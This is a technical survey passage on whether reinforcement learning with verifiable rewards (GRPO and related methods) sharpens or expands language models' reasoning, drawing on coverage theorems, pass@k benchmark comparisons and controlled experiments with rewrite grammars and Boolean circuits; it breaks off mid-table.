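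A group also gives no signal if all its answers are correct. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) gives the chance that a group of G answers is mixed as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that a single answer is correct. For groups of eight, that chance is 0.08% at p = 0.0001, 8% at p = 0.01, 99% at p = 0.5 and 8% again at p = 0.99. Most of the learning therefore comes from problems of medium difficulty. Larger groups help, but when p is small, the chance of a mixed group grows only in proportion to the number of answers. With 64 answers at p = 0.0001, 99.4% of groups still contain no correct answer.

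The practical limit is therefore the number of samples a developer can draw, which also limits what anyone can know about the base model. Wu and colleagues calculate that even 8,192 failures in a row are compatible, at the 95% level, with a success rate as high as about one in 2,700.

### How easier problems can help

So far, this section has considered each problem separately. A real model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on one can change its answers to others. Repeated training can therefore reach solutions that one round of filtering would almost never find.

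If a base model gets each step of a four-step problem right 5% of the time, and the steps succeed independently, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.05^4, or once in 160,000 tries. Only about one in 20,000 groups of eight attempts would contain a success, so training directly on this problem would almost certainly achieve nothing.

If the training set also contains easier problems that need only one of the steps, a group of eight answers to one of these has about a 34% chance of including a success, which GRPO can learn from. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, and the model performs the steps equally well in the four-step problem, it will solve that problem with probability 0.9^4, or about 66%. This can happen even if the judge never accepted a solution to the four-step problem during training.

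The chain has become about 105,000 times as likely. Best-of-n sampling from the base model would need about 171,000 candidates per problem to match that success rate. The change would probably count as expansion if each model were sampled 1,000 times, and as sharpening if each were sampled a million times.

The penalty doesn't rule this out either. With β at about 0.194, the ideal update multiplies the odds of success by a little over 170. That raises a 5% chance of success on a one-step problem to 90%. Applied directly to the four-step problem, it would raise a chance of one in 160,000 to only about 0.1%. But if training applies the penalty only on the easier problems, the four-step problem can still benefit from all four improvements.

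The example assumes that the four steps succeed or fail independently. If they all fail for the same reason, such as a misunderstood term in the question, the chain would succeed more often than once in 160,000 tries even before training, and training would account for less of the improvement. The example also assumes that the skills are reusable. If a step that works 90% of the time alone works only 50% of the time in the middle of a longer solution, the chain succeeds about 6% of the time. Finally, the example assumes that the model knows which steps to use and in what order. If the model picks the right sequence once in 1,000 attempts, its overall success rate is only 0.07%, even with reliable steps.

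Long chains of steps remain a problem even when all these assumptions hold. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a 20-step chain succeeds 12% of the time and a 50-step chain 0.5% of the time. Repeating the training can extend these limits, because four-step problems, now solved 66% of the time, provide plenty of mixed groups and can make the individual steps more reliable. But this requires problems of intermediate difficulty, and there may be none for an open research question. Experiments are needed to show whether models actually combine skills in this way.

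### Theorems about coverage

Theorists call the probability a base model gives to good answers its "coverage". Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it by the largest factor by which the ideal penalised model raises any answer's probability, so a large factor means poor coverage. They prove that in the worst case an algorithm must draw roughly as many samples as this factor, up to ceilings that depend on β and the number of adjustable parameters. The only alternative is to have the judge score a substantial share of all possible answers, which is infeasible for long texts.

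In the proof, only one answer is rewarded, and the algorithm isn't told which one. However well it explores, it must either keep sampling from the base model until that answer appears or search blindly through settings of the model's parameters, which takes time exponential in the number of parameters.

Choosing which answers to judge can reduce the number of verdicts needed. Ordinary training has the judge score whatever the model samples, so poor coverage increases the number of verdicts needed as well as the number of samples. Foster and colleagues designed an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that begins by requesting verdicts only on answers that differ enough from those it has already scored. The number of verdicts it needs doesn't depend on coverage, although the number of samples still does. This would help with a slow proof checker or a human judge, but generating a very rare proof would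 still take many samples.

These results assume a simplified model that scores answers using fixed features and adjusts only the weights on them, much like a language model with every layer frozen except the last. They also assume that such a model can represent the ideal distribution. The proof of the lower bound uses a single prompt, so the model has no other problems from which to learn a reusable step. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a model learning to solve four-step problems by starting with one-step ones.

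Another result in the same paper is closer to the four-step example. If each token in the ideal answer needs to become twice as likely, an answer of H tokens needs to become 2^H times as likely, which is about 10^15 for 50 tokens. In the four-step example, the factors are 18 for each step and 105,000 for the chain. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that requires computation depending on the factor for a single token. It explores one token at a time and can restart from partial answers, but it also requires the ideal distribution to have a suitable token-by-token form. The theorem does not cover training on easier problems, but the saving likewise comes from handling small factors separately instead of handling their product.

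*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies training in which the reward for an answer is the probability the model already gives it. The aim is to make the most probable answer come out more than half the time. The paper calls this "sharpening", a narrower use of the word than in the rest of the debate, since the most probable answer may be wrong. An algorithm that can only sample from the base model and read off probabilities needs a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to the inverse of the most probable answer's probability, which is 1,000 if that probability is one in 1,000. Training on best-of-n outputs comes close to this lower bound, provided the model can represent those outputs.

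Huang and colleagues also show that XPO, an algorithm that adds a bonus for exploring, can avoid the dependence on coverage. The number of samples it needs then depends on how much can be inferred about other answers from those seen so far. The theorem requires a clear gap between the probabilities of the most probable answer and the runner-up, and limits on how small the probabilities can be. It limits the number of samples needed, not the computing time. Foster and colleagues point out that no efficient way of carrying out XPO's update is known, even for their simplified models, so the two papers don't contradict each other.

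In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) ask how a base model gets good coverage. They define a coverage profile as the share of good answers that are at least N times less likely under the base model than under a reference distribution. Best-of-n with about N samples falls short of the reference by roughly this share. If 5% of the reference's good answers are more than 1,000 times rarer in the base model, about 1,000 samples per question should leave a shortfall of around 5 percentage points. Good coverage is therefore necessary and sufficient for best-of-n. For methods such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is "thought to be necessary".

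Learning to predict the next token provably tends to produce good coverage of the training data, and coverage can improve faster than the usual measure of prediction error. But in an experiment on a graph-reasoning task, coverage sometimes got worse while prediction kept improving, so the better predictor was not always the better starting point for selection. The theorem assumes that the model can represent the data distribution and that the data contains good answers to the task with reasonable frequency. The second assumption is plausible for school mathematics, but it is exactly what is in doubt for a proof nobody has found.

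### When gains on some problems cost others

Shared weights can also do harm, because an update that helps on most problems may hurt on a few. Liu formalizes this as a theorem in a single-author preprint from October 2026. Liu models a policy as a set of strategies, each with a fixed chance of solving each problem. The policy picks a strategy at random, using the same probabilities for every problem, and training shifts probability towards strategies with a high average success rate.

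Suppose 90 of 100 problems can be solved only by strategy A and the other ten only by strategy B, and each strategy always works on its own problems. A base model that uses A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time has a pass@1 of 74%. If training raises A's share to 99%, pass@1 rises to 89%. But with 20 attempts per problem, the base model solves 99.9% of the problems on average, while the trained model, which tries B only 1% of the time, solves 91.8%.

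Liu proves that if each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can, any gain in pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. The strategies' probabilities sum to 1, so one can rise only if another falls, which lowers the success rate on the problems that only the other can solve. In the example, preventing any drop on the ten B problems would mean leaving B's probability at 20%, and pass@1 would stay at 74%.

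The paper's subtitle, "Every pass@1 Gain Has a pass@k Price", is a stronger claim than this theorem. To show that the base model overtakes the trained one at large k, Liu also assumes that the hardest problems depend only on strategies whose average success is below the base model's pass@1. Without this assumption, a loss on some problem may never appear in the overall pass@k curve.

It also isn't enough for each strategy to be the best at something. Liu gives an example in which two specialists each solve their own problem every time, while a third strategy solves each of those problems 96% of the time and a third problem every time. Shifting probability from the specialists to the third strategy can raise overall accuracy without lowering the success rate on any problem. The appendix also assumes that every strategy has some chance of solving every problem, which conflicts with strict exclusivity.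 A second version of the theorem avoids this conflict by requiring only that each strategy be far better than the others on some problems.

Liu also shows that if every problem had its own independent policy, ideal training would never lower any success rate. This agrees with the result of Wu and colleagues for separate questions. The losses in this theory therefore come from sharing across problems, which also makes the four-step example work.

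Liu's evidence from real models is slight. In one published comparison on olympiad-level problems, the GRPO-trained model led the base model by 15 percentage points at one attempt but trailed it by 0.8 points at 256. On an easier set, the base model had not caught up by 256 attempts. Liu describes the first result as corroboration, not proof. Even in the theory, the base model's lead need not last. As long as the trained model keeps some probability on each strategy, the gap shrinks towards zero as the number of attempts grows. In the example with A and B, both models solve over 99.99% of the problems at 1,000 attempts.

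The more serious objection is that the model of training leaves out two ways a language model could improve. A language model reads the problem before it chooses a method, so training could teach it to use A on the first 90 problems and B on the other ten, which would raise pass@1 to 100%. Training could also make a strategy more reliable, such as by raising each step in the four-step example from 5% to 90%. Liu's claim that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" holds only if neither of these happens.

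## Comparing trained models with their base models on benchmarks

Researchers test whether RLVR sharpens or expands real models by sampling them many times before and after training and comparing the results. Yue and colleagues started most of the current argument with such a comparison, drawing up to 1,024 answers per problem from each model.

### Where the curves cross

Most of the models Yue and colleagues tested had been trained on mathematics. Some came from SimpleRLZoo, a project that had applied GRPO to Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, rewarding only correct final answers. Yue and colleagues added Oat-Zero and DAPO, two models with high AIME scores, as well as two coding models and one that solves geometry problems from images. They compared each model with its starting model, which for coding and images had already been through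 some fine-tuning.

Both models in a pair received the same prompt and sampling settings, including a temperature of 0.6. The prompts contained no worked examples. This put the base models at a disadvantage, because without examples they often write badly formatted or nonsensical answers.

With one attempt per problem, the trained models were clearly better. The base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then moved ahead. On Minerva, a set of 272 science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points, or roughly 24 questions, when each model had 128 attempts per question. The coding and image models followed the same pattern.

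The trained models also solved few problems that their base models missed. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a published excerpt from a coding benchmark, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately with six algorithms, using 2,000 competition problems. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems kept out of training, all six trained models solved slightly more problems than the base model when given 256 attempts at each (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). The lead was at most six problems, and it disappeared when GRPO training continued.

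| GRPO training | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, unseen problems | Pass@256, unseen problems | Pass@256, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| 150 steps | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| 300 steps | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| 450 steps | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

The last 300 steps raised pass@1 by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 points on unseen problems from the same collection. Over the same steps, coverage of the unseen problems fell by more than 4 points. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from training too long on too few problems.

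Other changes did not remove the deficit. Drawing 32 answers per group instead of 8 helped a little at high k, as did making the trained model's output as random as the base model's. A small penalty for moving away from the base model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse, although in the idealised theory such a penalty keeps every solution reachable.

### Lucky answers

Lucky guesses can add a lot to pass@k when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing uniformly at random would have a 12% chance of hitting the right one in 128 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. Models don't guess uniformly, but a base model that tries many different answers can get some problems right by chance.

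Trained models probably benefit less from lucky guesses because they repeat answers more often. Wu and colleagues drew 32 answers per question and measured the entropy of the final answers, which is zero when all the answers are the same. For DAPO, entropy fell from 1.61 before training to 0.61 after. A base model could overtake its trained version at high k partly by making more distinct guesses.

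Yue and colleagues tried to rule out lucky guesses by reading the models' reasoning. On GSM8K, they checked problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed 12 problems that the base model could sometimes guess without writing any reasoning. Excluding one ambiguous case, the base model had sound solutions to five of six hard problems, and the trained model to four of six. These checks show that many of the base model's rare successes come from sound reasoning, but six AIME problems are too few to estimate how many.

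Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) automated the check in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K responses has both a correct answer and a correct chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning. They applied it to DAPO and its 32-billion-parameter base model, a pair that Yue and colleagues had also tested on AIME 2024. The base model again caught up when only answers counted, but the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024 when the reasoning also had to be correct.

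If that result is right, training expanded the set of problems that the model could solve soundly within 1,024 attempts. The result depends on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter language model that read each solution several times. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand and reported results under three rules, which required the judge to approve a solution in at least one, most or all of its readings.

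Errors by this judge could favour either the base model or the trained model. Suppose the base model reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning 20 times, and the judge has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting each solution. The chance that it accepts at least one is 88%, which would help the base model. But Wen and colleagues also require the reasoning to be complete, so the judge can reject a valid solution that skips steps, which would hurt a base model that writes tersely.

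The reply also doesn't account for the largest gap Yue and colleagues reported, which was on Minerva. Wen and colleagues found no improvement from training there, even when they graded the reasoning too. They suggest the cause is a mismatch in subject, since DAPO trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, while Minerva contains a lot of physics. On MATH500 and AMC 2023, another competition set, the base model solved most problems soundly within a few attempts, which left little room for a difference. Luck can't explain the coding results either, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by accident.

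Wen and colleagues add a theorem about why training improves reasoning even though the verifier doesn't check it. If sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning, sound reasoning has a positive advantage on average. For example, suppose half of a model's answers to the cookie problem use sound reasoning, and that sound reasoning gives 6 in 90% of cases and flawed reasoning in 10%. The mean and standard deviation of the reward are both 0.5, so answers with sound reasoning have an average advantage of +0.8 and those with flawed reasoning −0.8. This explains why sound reasoning becomes more common, but it applies to sound reasoning that the model already produces, so it is compatible with pure sharpening.

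### Whether the base model already had the reasoning

Yue and colleagues make a stronger claim than that the base model solves the same problems. They say that all the reasoning paths of the trained model already exist in the base model. Their evidence is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

For two AIME problems, researchers drew 16 answers each from the base model and its trained version. They then calculated each answer's perplexity under the base model, which measures how improbable that model finds the text. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1. The trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so they were the kind of text that the base model tends to write.

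Two problems are a small sample, and an average over tokens can hide the step that matters. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has a perplexity of 1.10. If the token that introduces the decisive idea had a probability of one in a million, the perplexity would rise only to about 1.12. The answer would still look ordinary, even though the base model would almost never write that token. Low perplexity therefore shows that the trained model writes in a familiar way, but it is much weaker evidence that the base model would have found the idea.

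Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model across the whole pass@k curve. They conclude that distillation can introduce new reasoning patterns, while current RLVR does not.

The comparison shows that a small model can learn more from a teacher than it did from its own samples and an answer key, but it doesn't show where the teacher's ability came from. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, was itself trained with RLVR from a much larger base model, and Yue and colleagues did not compare the two.

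Wu and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They trained copies of one 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems, either to imitate worked solutions or with DAPO's version of RLVR. Imitation kept or increased coverage at 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, while RLVR reduced it on four and increased it on two. On Minerva, RLVR scored higher than imitation with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but with 256 attempts imitation reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and RLVR 55.2%. The worked solutions gave the model information that an answer key doesn't contain, so this result is expected if RLVR can only reinforce what the model samples.

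### Longer training on more varied tasks

The main counterexample comes from ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025). According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject and stopped before real exploration could begin. The team took a 1.5-billion-parameter model already distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained it for much longer, with several measures to keep its output varied. They reported that the trained model could solve problems it could not solve before.

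Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's eight authors, tested ProRL with far larger sampling budgets, up to 8,192 attempts on mathematics and 16,384 on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. The puzzles included some that the ProRL team had singled out as hard for the base model.

Much of the apparent expansion disappeared when the base model had enough attempts. In a hard version of graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours, training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 12% to 96%. With 2,048 attempts, the base and trained models both solved every puzzle. Both also eventually solved every puzzle of eight other types.

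At the largest budget tested, the trained model was still ahead on three types of task: graph colouring with 20 points, a one-dimensional version of the ARC puzzles (in which the solver infers a rule from examples), and boxnet. These results are the study's best evidence for expansion, though a larger budget might close the gap.

On three other tasks, the trained model fell behind. In leg counting, the trained model solved 28% of the puzzles with one attempt each, and the base model solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts, the trained model solved only 30% and the base model solved 40%. The trained model improved little with more attempts because it kept failing on the same puzzles.

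Wu and colleagues counted the questions that each trained model gained and lost across all their benchmarks. The percentages below are shares of the questions that the base model had solved or failed.

| Trained model | Base solved | Lost after training | Base failed | Gained after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,563 | 163 (6.4%) | 841 | 36 (4.3%) |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,563 | 175 (6.8%) | 841 | 48 (5.7%) |
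| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,771 | 56 (2.0%) | 633 | 28 (4.4%) |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,771 | 86 (3.1%) | 633 | 26 (4.1%) |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,441 | 23 (0.9%) | 509 | 8 (1.6%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,497 | 23 (0.9%) | 453 | 16 (3.5%) |
| OLMo-2 1B | 865 | 104 (12.0%) | 682 | 83 (12.2%) |
| Open Vision Reasoner 7B | 785 | 4 (0.5%) | 519 | 3 (0.6%) |

The main finding is that every model lost more questions than it gained. But even if training changed nothing, some questions would switch by chance, about equally often in each direction. The claim that losses outweigh gains is well supported for some models, such as the second ProRL model, whose 175 losses and 48 gains are far too uneven to be due to chance. It is weak for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, OLMo-2 and the vision model, whose splits could be due to chance.

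The raw counts also depend on how many questions each base model had already solved. The second ProRL model's base had solved three times as many questions as it had failed. The trained model lost 6.8% of the questions its base had solved and gained 5.7% of those its base had failed. In mathematics alone, ProRL lost 62 of 1,411 questions (4.4%) and gained 9 of 136 (6.6%). Chance switching alone would make the percentage gained look larger whenever the base model solves most questions, so these figures don't prove expansion. They do show that a benchmark the base model nearly completes is poorly suited to detecting expansion.

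Lucky answers may also account for some of the losses. On AIME 2024, ProRL's base model reached 93.3% with 8,192 attempts and the first ProRL model reached 83.3%, a difference of three problems. Even uniform guessing would almost certainly hit any given AIME answer in that many attempts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks that check only final answers can distort results when models get so many attempts.

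### Explanations for the narrowing

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* explains the conflicting results by the length of training. It derives the average change in a token's logit, the number from which the model calculates the token's probability. When advantages average zero, as they do within a GRPO group, the formula reduces to

average change in logit = learning rate × probability of the token × its advantage

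The change is proportional to how often the model already chooses the token, so a rare token changes very little, however good it is. Suppose a model begins a solution with a familiar method 50% of the time, a useless one 49.9% of the time and a rare one 0.1% of the time. The familiar method succeeds in 60% of cases, the useless one never and the rare one always. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, their advantages are about 0.3, −0.3 and 0.7. Multiplying these by the probabilities gives an increase for the familiar method over 200 times as large as for the rare one, so the rare method becomes less likely relative to the familiar one, even though it works better.

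The order changes once the model uses the familiar method almost all the time. If it uses that method 99.9% of the time and splits the rest equally between the other two, the familiar method's success rate is nearly the same as the average, so its advantage almost vanishes. The rare method's logit then rises about twice as fast as the familiar method's. In this second stage, further training could widen what the model can do.

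The argument holds only if the rare method works better than the familiar one, so the rare method gains no advantage when the familiar one always succeeds. The model must also sample the rare method, which at a probability of 0.05% would appear in only about one in every 250 groups of eight samples. The formula also treats each token separately, so it leaves out any help from training on other problems.

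Observed training runs do not clearly follow the two stages. Wu and colleagues tracked RLVR on a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 300 steps. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, coverage rose above its starting level partway through training and ended below it, the reverse of the predicted order. On OlympiadBench, the number of questions gained fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while the number lost rose from 22 to 61. All 300 steps could still belong to the first stage, but researchers can test this only if they know in advance when the second stage should begin.

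Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied where in a solution a model's choices narrow. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) or as 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. A program can list every solution, so Zhou and Li could measure what share of them a model finds. They called the first number and operation, such as "4 ×", the entrance to a solution.

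Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO and drew 320 answers to each of 150 new puzzles. Between training steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rose from 5% to 29%, but the average share of each puzzle's solutions that the model found fell from 34% to 11%. The model also solved fewer puzzles when allowed 256 attempts at each, with pass@256 falling from 60% to 39%.

The result depends heavily on which earlier model the final one is compared with. The base model had a pass@256 of only 23%, mostly because fewer than 3% of its answers were in a valid format. The final model had a wider range than the base model but a narrower one than the model at step 50. An early gain in coverage may show only that a model has learned to format its answers, so Zhou and Li measured narrowing from step 50.

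Zhou and Li measured how much less probable training had made valid solutions, and found that the narrowing occurred mostly near the start of the solution. Before the first operation, log-probability fell by an average of 4.5 nats per token, making each token about 90 times less likely. In the rest of the solution, it fell by only 0.28 nats per token. A second training run, using GRPO, showed the same pattern.

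The trained model could still complete many of the solutions that it no longer started. When Zhou and Li supplied only an entrance, such as "Let me try: 4 ×", the chance of a valid solution through that entrance rose from 2% to 21%. For 28 entrances that the model had used at step 50 but never chose in 320 attempts at step 275, it succeeded 53% of the time when given the entrance. From sampling alone, these solutions would have seemed completely lost.

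Models, including base models, may be able to do more than their samples show. If a base model fails a problem a thousand times but solves it after a short hint about the first step, it already had the skill to finish and was missing only that step. A trained model that finds the step without a hint has learned something useful. Whether that counts as new reasoning depends on whether the hard part was finding the first step or doing the calculation that follows.

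No program can list all the solutions to problems on ordinary mathematics benchmarks, so Zhou and Li measured the variety of first calculations. SimpleRLZoo's training reduced this variety by 30% in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 41% in a 14-billion-parameter model, while pass@64 hardly changed. In OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model that had first learned from worked solutions and from preferences between answers, the RLVR stage reduced variety by only about 10%, and pass@64 rose from 78.4% to 82.8%. Narrowing is therefore not an inevitable result of RLVR, although the comparison can't show which difference between the two training recipes mattered.

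The choice of training problems appears to be one such difference. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) divided a set of competition problems by difficulty and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on different parts of the set. They had removed problems still unsolved after an initial training run, so even the "hard" problems could be solved with training. After 512 steps, pass@128 was as follows.

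| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on easy problems reduced coverage everywhere, while training on hard ones roughly preserved it. The two increases over the starting model are small, and the one on MATH500 is a single problem. When training on hard problems continued to 2,048 steps, total coverage fell because the model began to fail problems it used to solve. But on problems the starting model had never solved, pass@128 kept rising, which it did not do when the model was trained on the full set.

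That last measurement favours expansion, but selecting problems the starting model has failed exaggerates the gain. If a model has a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 53% chance of failing 128 times in a row. Given another 128 attempts, the same model, without further training, would have a 47% chance of solving the problem at least once. The steady rise during training and the contrast with the full set are more convincing than the number of "unsolvable" problems solved.

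Nguyen and colleagues attribute the pattern to primacy bias, a tendency for early learning to limit later learning. In a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, RLVR narrowed a classifier that had already trained on an uneven mix of digits, but not one that started from random weights. In language models, they could closely approximate the effect of RLVR by adding up the effects of each small change in the weights. The same approximation failed badly for models trained by imitation. They conclude that RLVR mostly reuses features the base model already has, which fits the contrast with distillation. However, the imitation-trained models had changed far more overall, so the amount of change, rather than the training method, may explain some of the difference.

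These results offer a plausible reason why ProRL gained more on puzzles than on mathematics. The base model solves few unfamiliar puzzles, so it has little to forget, and newly solved puzzles make up most of the total. It already solves many school and competition mathematics problems, so forgetting a few of them can offset real gains in the total.

### Training data, model size and budgets

The choice of base model affects what a high pass@k means, because a model that saw a benchmark solution in training may recall it after many attempts instead of working it out. Most of these studies use Qwen2.5, whose training data outsiders can't inspect. Wen and colleagues say they can't distinguish recall from reasoning on MATH500 and AMC 2023. AIME 2025 avoids this problem because it appeared after the model's training data ended, and the trained model's advantage in sound reasoning was especially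 clear there. But it has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than 3 percentage points.

The largest models in these comparisons have 32 billion parameters, and none is a frontier model. Running the same test on a frontier system would require thousands of answers from both the finished model and the version from just before RLVR. The smaller models don't show a clear trend with size either. The two 14-billion-parameter models that Wu and colleagues tested lost under 1% of their base models' successes, while ProRL's lost more than 6%, but the training recipes differed. When Zhou and Li compared two sizes trained with the same recipe, the larger one lost more variety.

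Training budgets were small too. Yue and colleagues' own runs lasted up to 450 steps with groups of eight answers, and they stopped the run with groups of 32 after 220 steps because they lacked the resources to continue. DeepSeek's run was more than 20 times as long, with groups of 16, although steps are not directly comparable between projects. Yue and colleagues left open whether larger-scale RLVR would eventually overtake the base model.

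## Experiments in which the model's training data are known

When a base model fails a benchmark problem a thousand times and its trained version solves it, the reasoning behind the solution may have been absent from the base model or just rare. Benchmark results seldom show which, because outsiders can't inspect most models' pretraining data. Some researchers have therefore trained small models from scratch on data they generated themselves, or taught existing models functions they had just invented. They know which skills the model was trained on and which combinations were absent from its training, and in many of these tasks a program can check every step the model writes.

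### Shortcuts in a rewrite grammar

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a language of 20 letters. Each letter has one to three strings it can expand into, and no two letters share a string, so a string always contracts back to the same letter. Suppose a expands to bc, b to dff and c to ae. The word dffae then contracts to a in three steps: dff becomes b (giving bae), ae becomes c (giving bc), and bc becomes a.

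The model was a 12-layer network pretrained on random sequences of single expansions and contractions. The sequences had no goal, and none skipped a step. In later training, the model was given the result of expanding a letter several times and asked to contract it back to that letter. The verifier gave a score of 1 if the output had the right format and ended in the right letter, and 0 otherwise. It did not check whether each contraction followed the rules.

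The model could write at most 256 tokens. A solution that takes one step at a time fits within that limit on the easiest of five levels, but is one step too long on the second and two steps too long on the third. The last two levels, which did not appear in training, are harder still. Beyond the first level, the model can succeed only by shortening the solution. It can do this validly by merging successive steps (contracting bae straight to a) or independent ones (contracting dffae straight to bc), which Abdulsalam and colleagues call macro and parallel contractions. It can also shorten the solution invalidly, by writing a contraction that no combination of rules allows.

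With 1,024 attempts at each of 80 test problems, the base model solved 14, or 17.5%. Ten of these were on the first level, three on the second and one on the third. On the two hardest levels, it failed all of its roughly 33,000 attempts. If its success rate was the same on all of those problems, that rate was very probably below one in 10,000. After GRPO, the model could solve problems on these levels within 16 attempts.

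Rejection fine-tuning on the same prompts improved faster at first but then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving. The gap between the two methods was widest on the hardest levels. Early in GRPO training, successful solutions consisted mostly of single steps. Macro contractions began to spread after about 5,000 iterations and overtook single steps at about 12,500, and parallel contractions became common later. By the end, most macro contractions repeated shortcuts that the model had already used at earlier checkpoints.

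At a budget of 1,024 samples, this is expansion, and because the training data are known, we can rule out that the model was reproducing shortcuts from them. But the result depended heavily on pretraining. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how strongly the pretraining data favoured contractions. When a word allowed three expansions and one contraction, their usual setting chose the contraction 57% of the time and a neutral setting chose it 25% of the time. GRPO never reliably produced macro or parallel contractions when the weighting was weak, or when the data contained as many contractions as a more successful setting but fewer of them in a row. Apparently the base model had to be trained on runs of successive contractions, which GRPO then compressed into single steps.

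### What failed answers contribute

Rejection fine-tuning also produced many steps that were not in the original rules, but most of them were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by following one feature, such as a particular invalid contraction, through a GRPO group. Suppose n of the G answers succeed, and the feature occurs in k+ of the successes and k− of the failures. GRPO's advantage formula then gives

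advantage of a success = √((G − n)/n)

advantage of a failure = −√(n/(G − n))

Adding up the advantages of all the answers that contain the feature gives

√(n(G − n)) × (k+/n − k−/(G − n))

The factor in front of the bracket is positive, so the sign of the bracket determines the direction of the change. GRPO makes a feature more likely if it occurs in a larger share of the successes than of the failures, and less likely if the reverse is true. The derivation ignores the penalty for moving away from the base model and GRPO's limits on the size of each update.

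Suppose two of eight answers succeed, as in the cookie example, and an invalid step occurs in one success and five failures. The bracket is 1/2 − 5/6 = −1/3, so GRPO makes the step less likely. Rejection fine-tuning discards the six failures and trains on both successes, so the model learns to copy the invalid step along with the sound steps around it.

This contrast is less sharp than it looks. The invalid step occurs in six of the eight answers but in only half of the accepted ones, so a model that learned to imitate the accepted answers would also use it less often than before. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that, with unlimited samples and very small updates, rejection fine-tuning changes the model in the same direction as a policy gradient. They attribute the difference to repeated copying from small samples, and they used groups of only four answers.

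The two methods also weight problems differently. In a group of four, the advantages of the successful answers add up to about 1.7 if one answer succeeds and to zero if all four do. Rejection fine-tuning trains on one answer in the first case and on four in the second, so easy problems are overrepresented in its training data. This could explain part of the plateau even if invalid steps did no harm.

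GRPO's comparison also can't detect an invalid step that happens to lead to the right answer, such as the accidental 4 + 2 = 6. In the grammar, an invalid contraction presumably leads to the wrong letter more often than a valid one does, which gives GRPO some signal in favor of valid contractions.

### Boolean circuits

A small model could have memorised its shortcuts as fixed strings of letters. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model with 4 billion parameters. It had to simplify Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false inputs through gates such as AND, OR and XOR (true when exactly one input is true). For example, A XOR (B XOR B) simplifies to A, because B XOR B is always false.

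The researchers replaced the names of the gates with meaningless tokens and used worked examples to teach the model what each gate does and how to remove one gate at a time. Then they ran GRPO with a limit of 128 tokens. Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose step-by-step solutions fit within the limit, but it rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasingly hard levels within 16 attempts. A program checked every step and found that no successful solution relied on an invalid step.

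The inputs had different names in every problem, so the model couldn't rely on memorised strings. None of the shortcuts below appeared in the worked examples.

| Shortcut | Needed during GRPO | Correct uses on new circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) = X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
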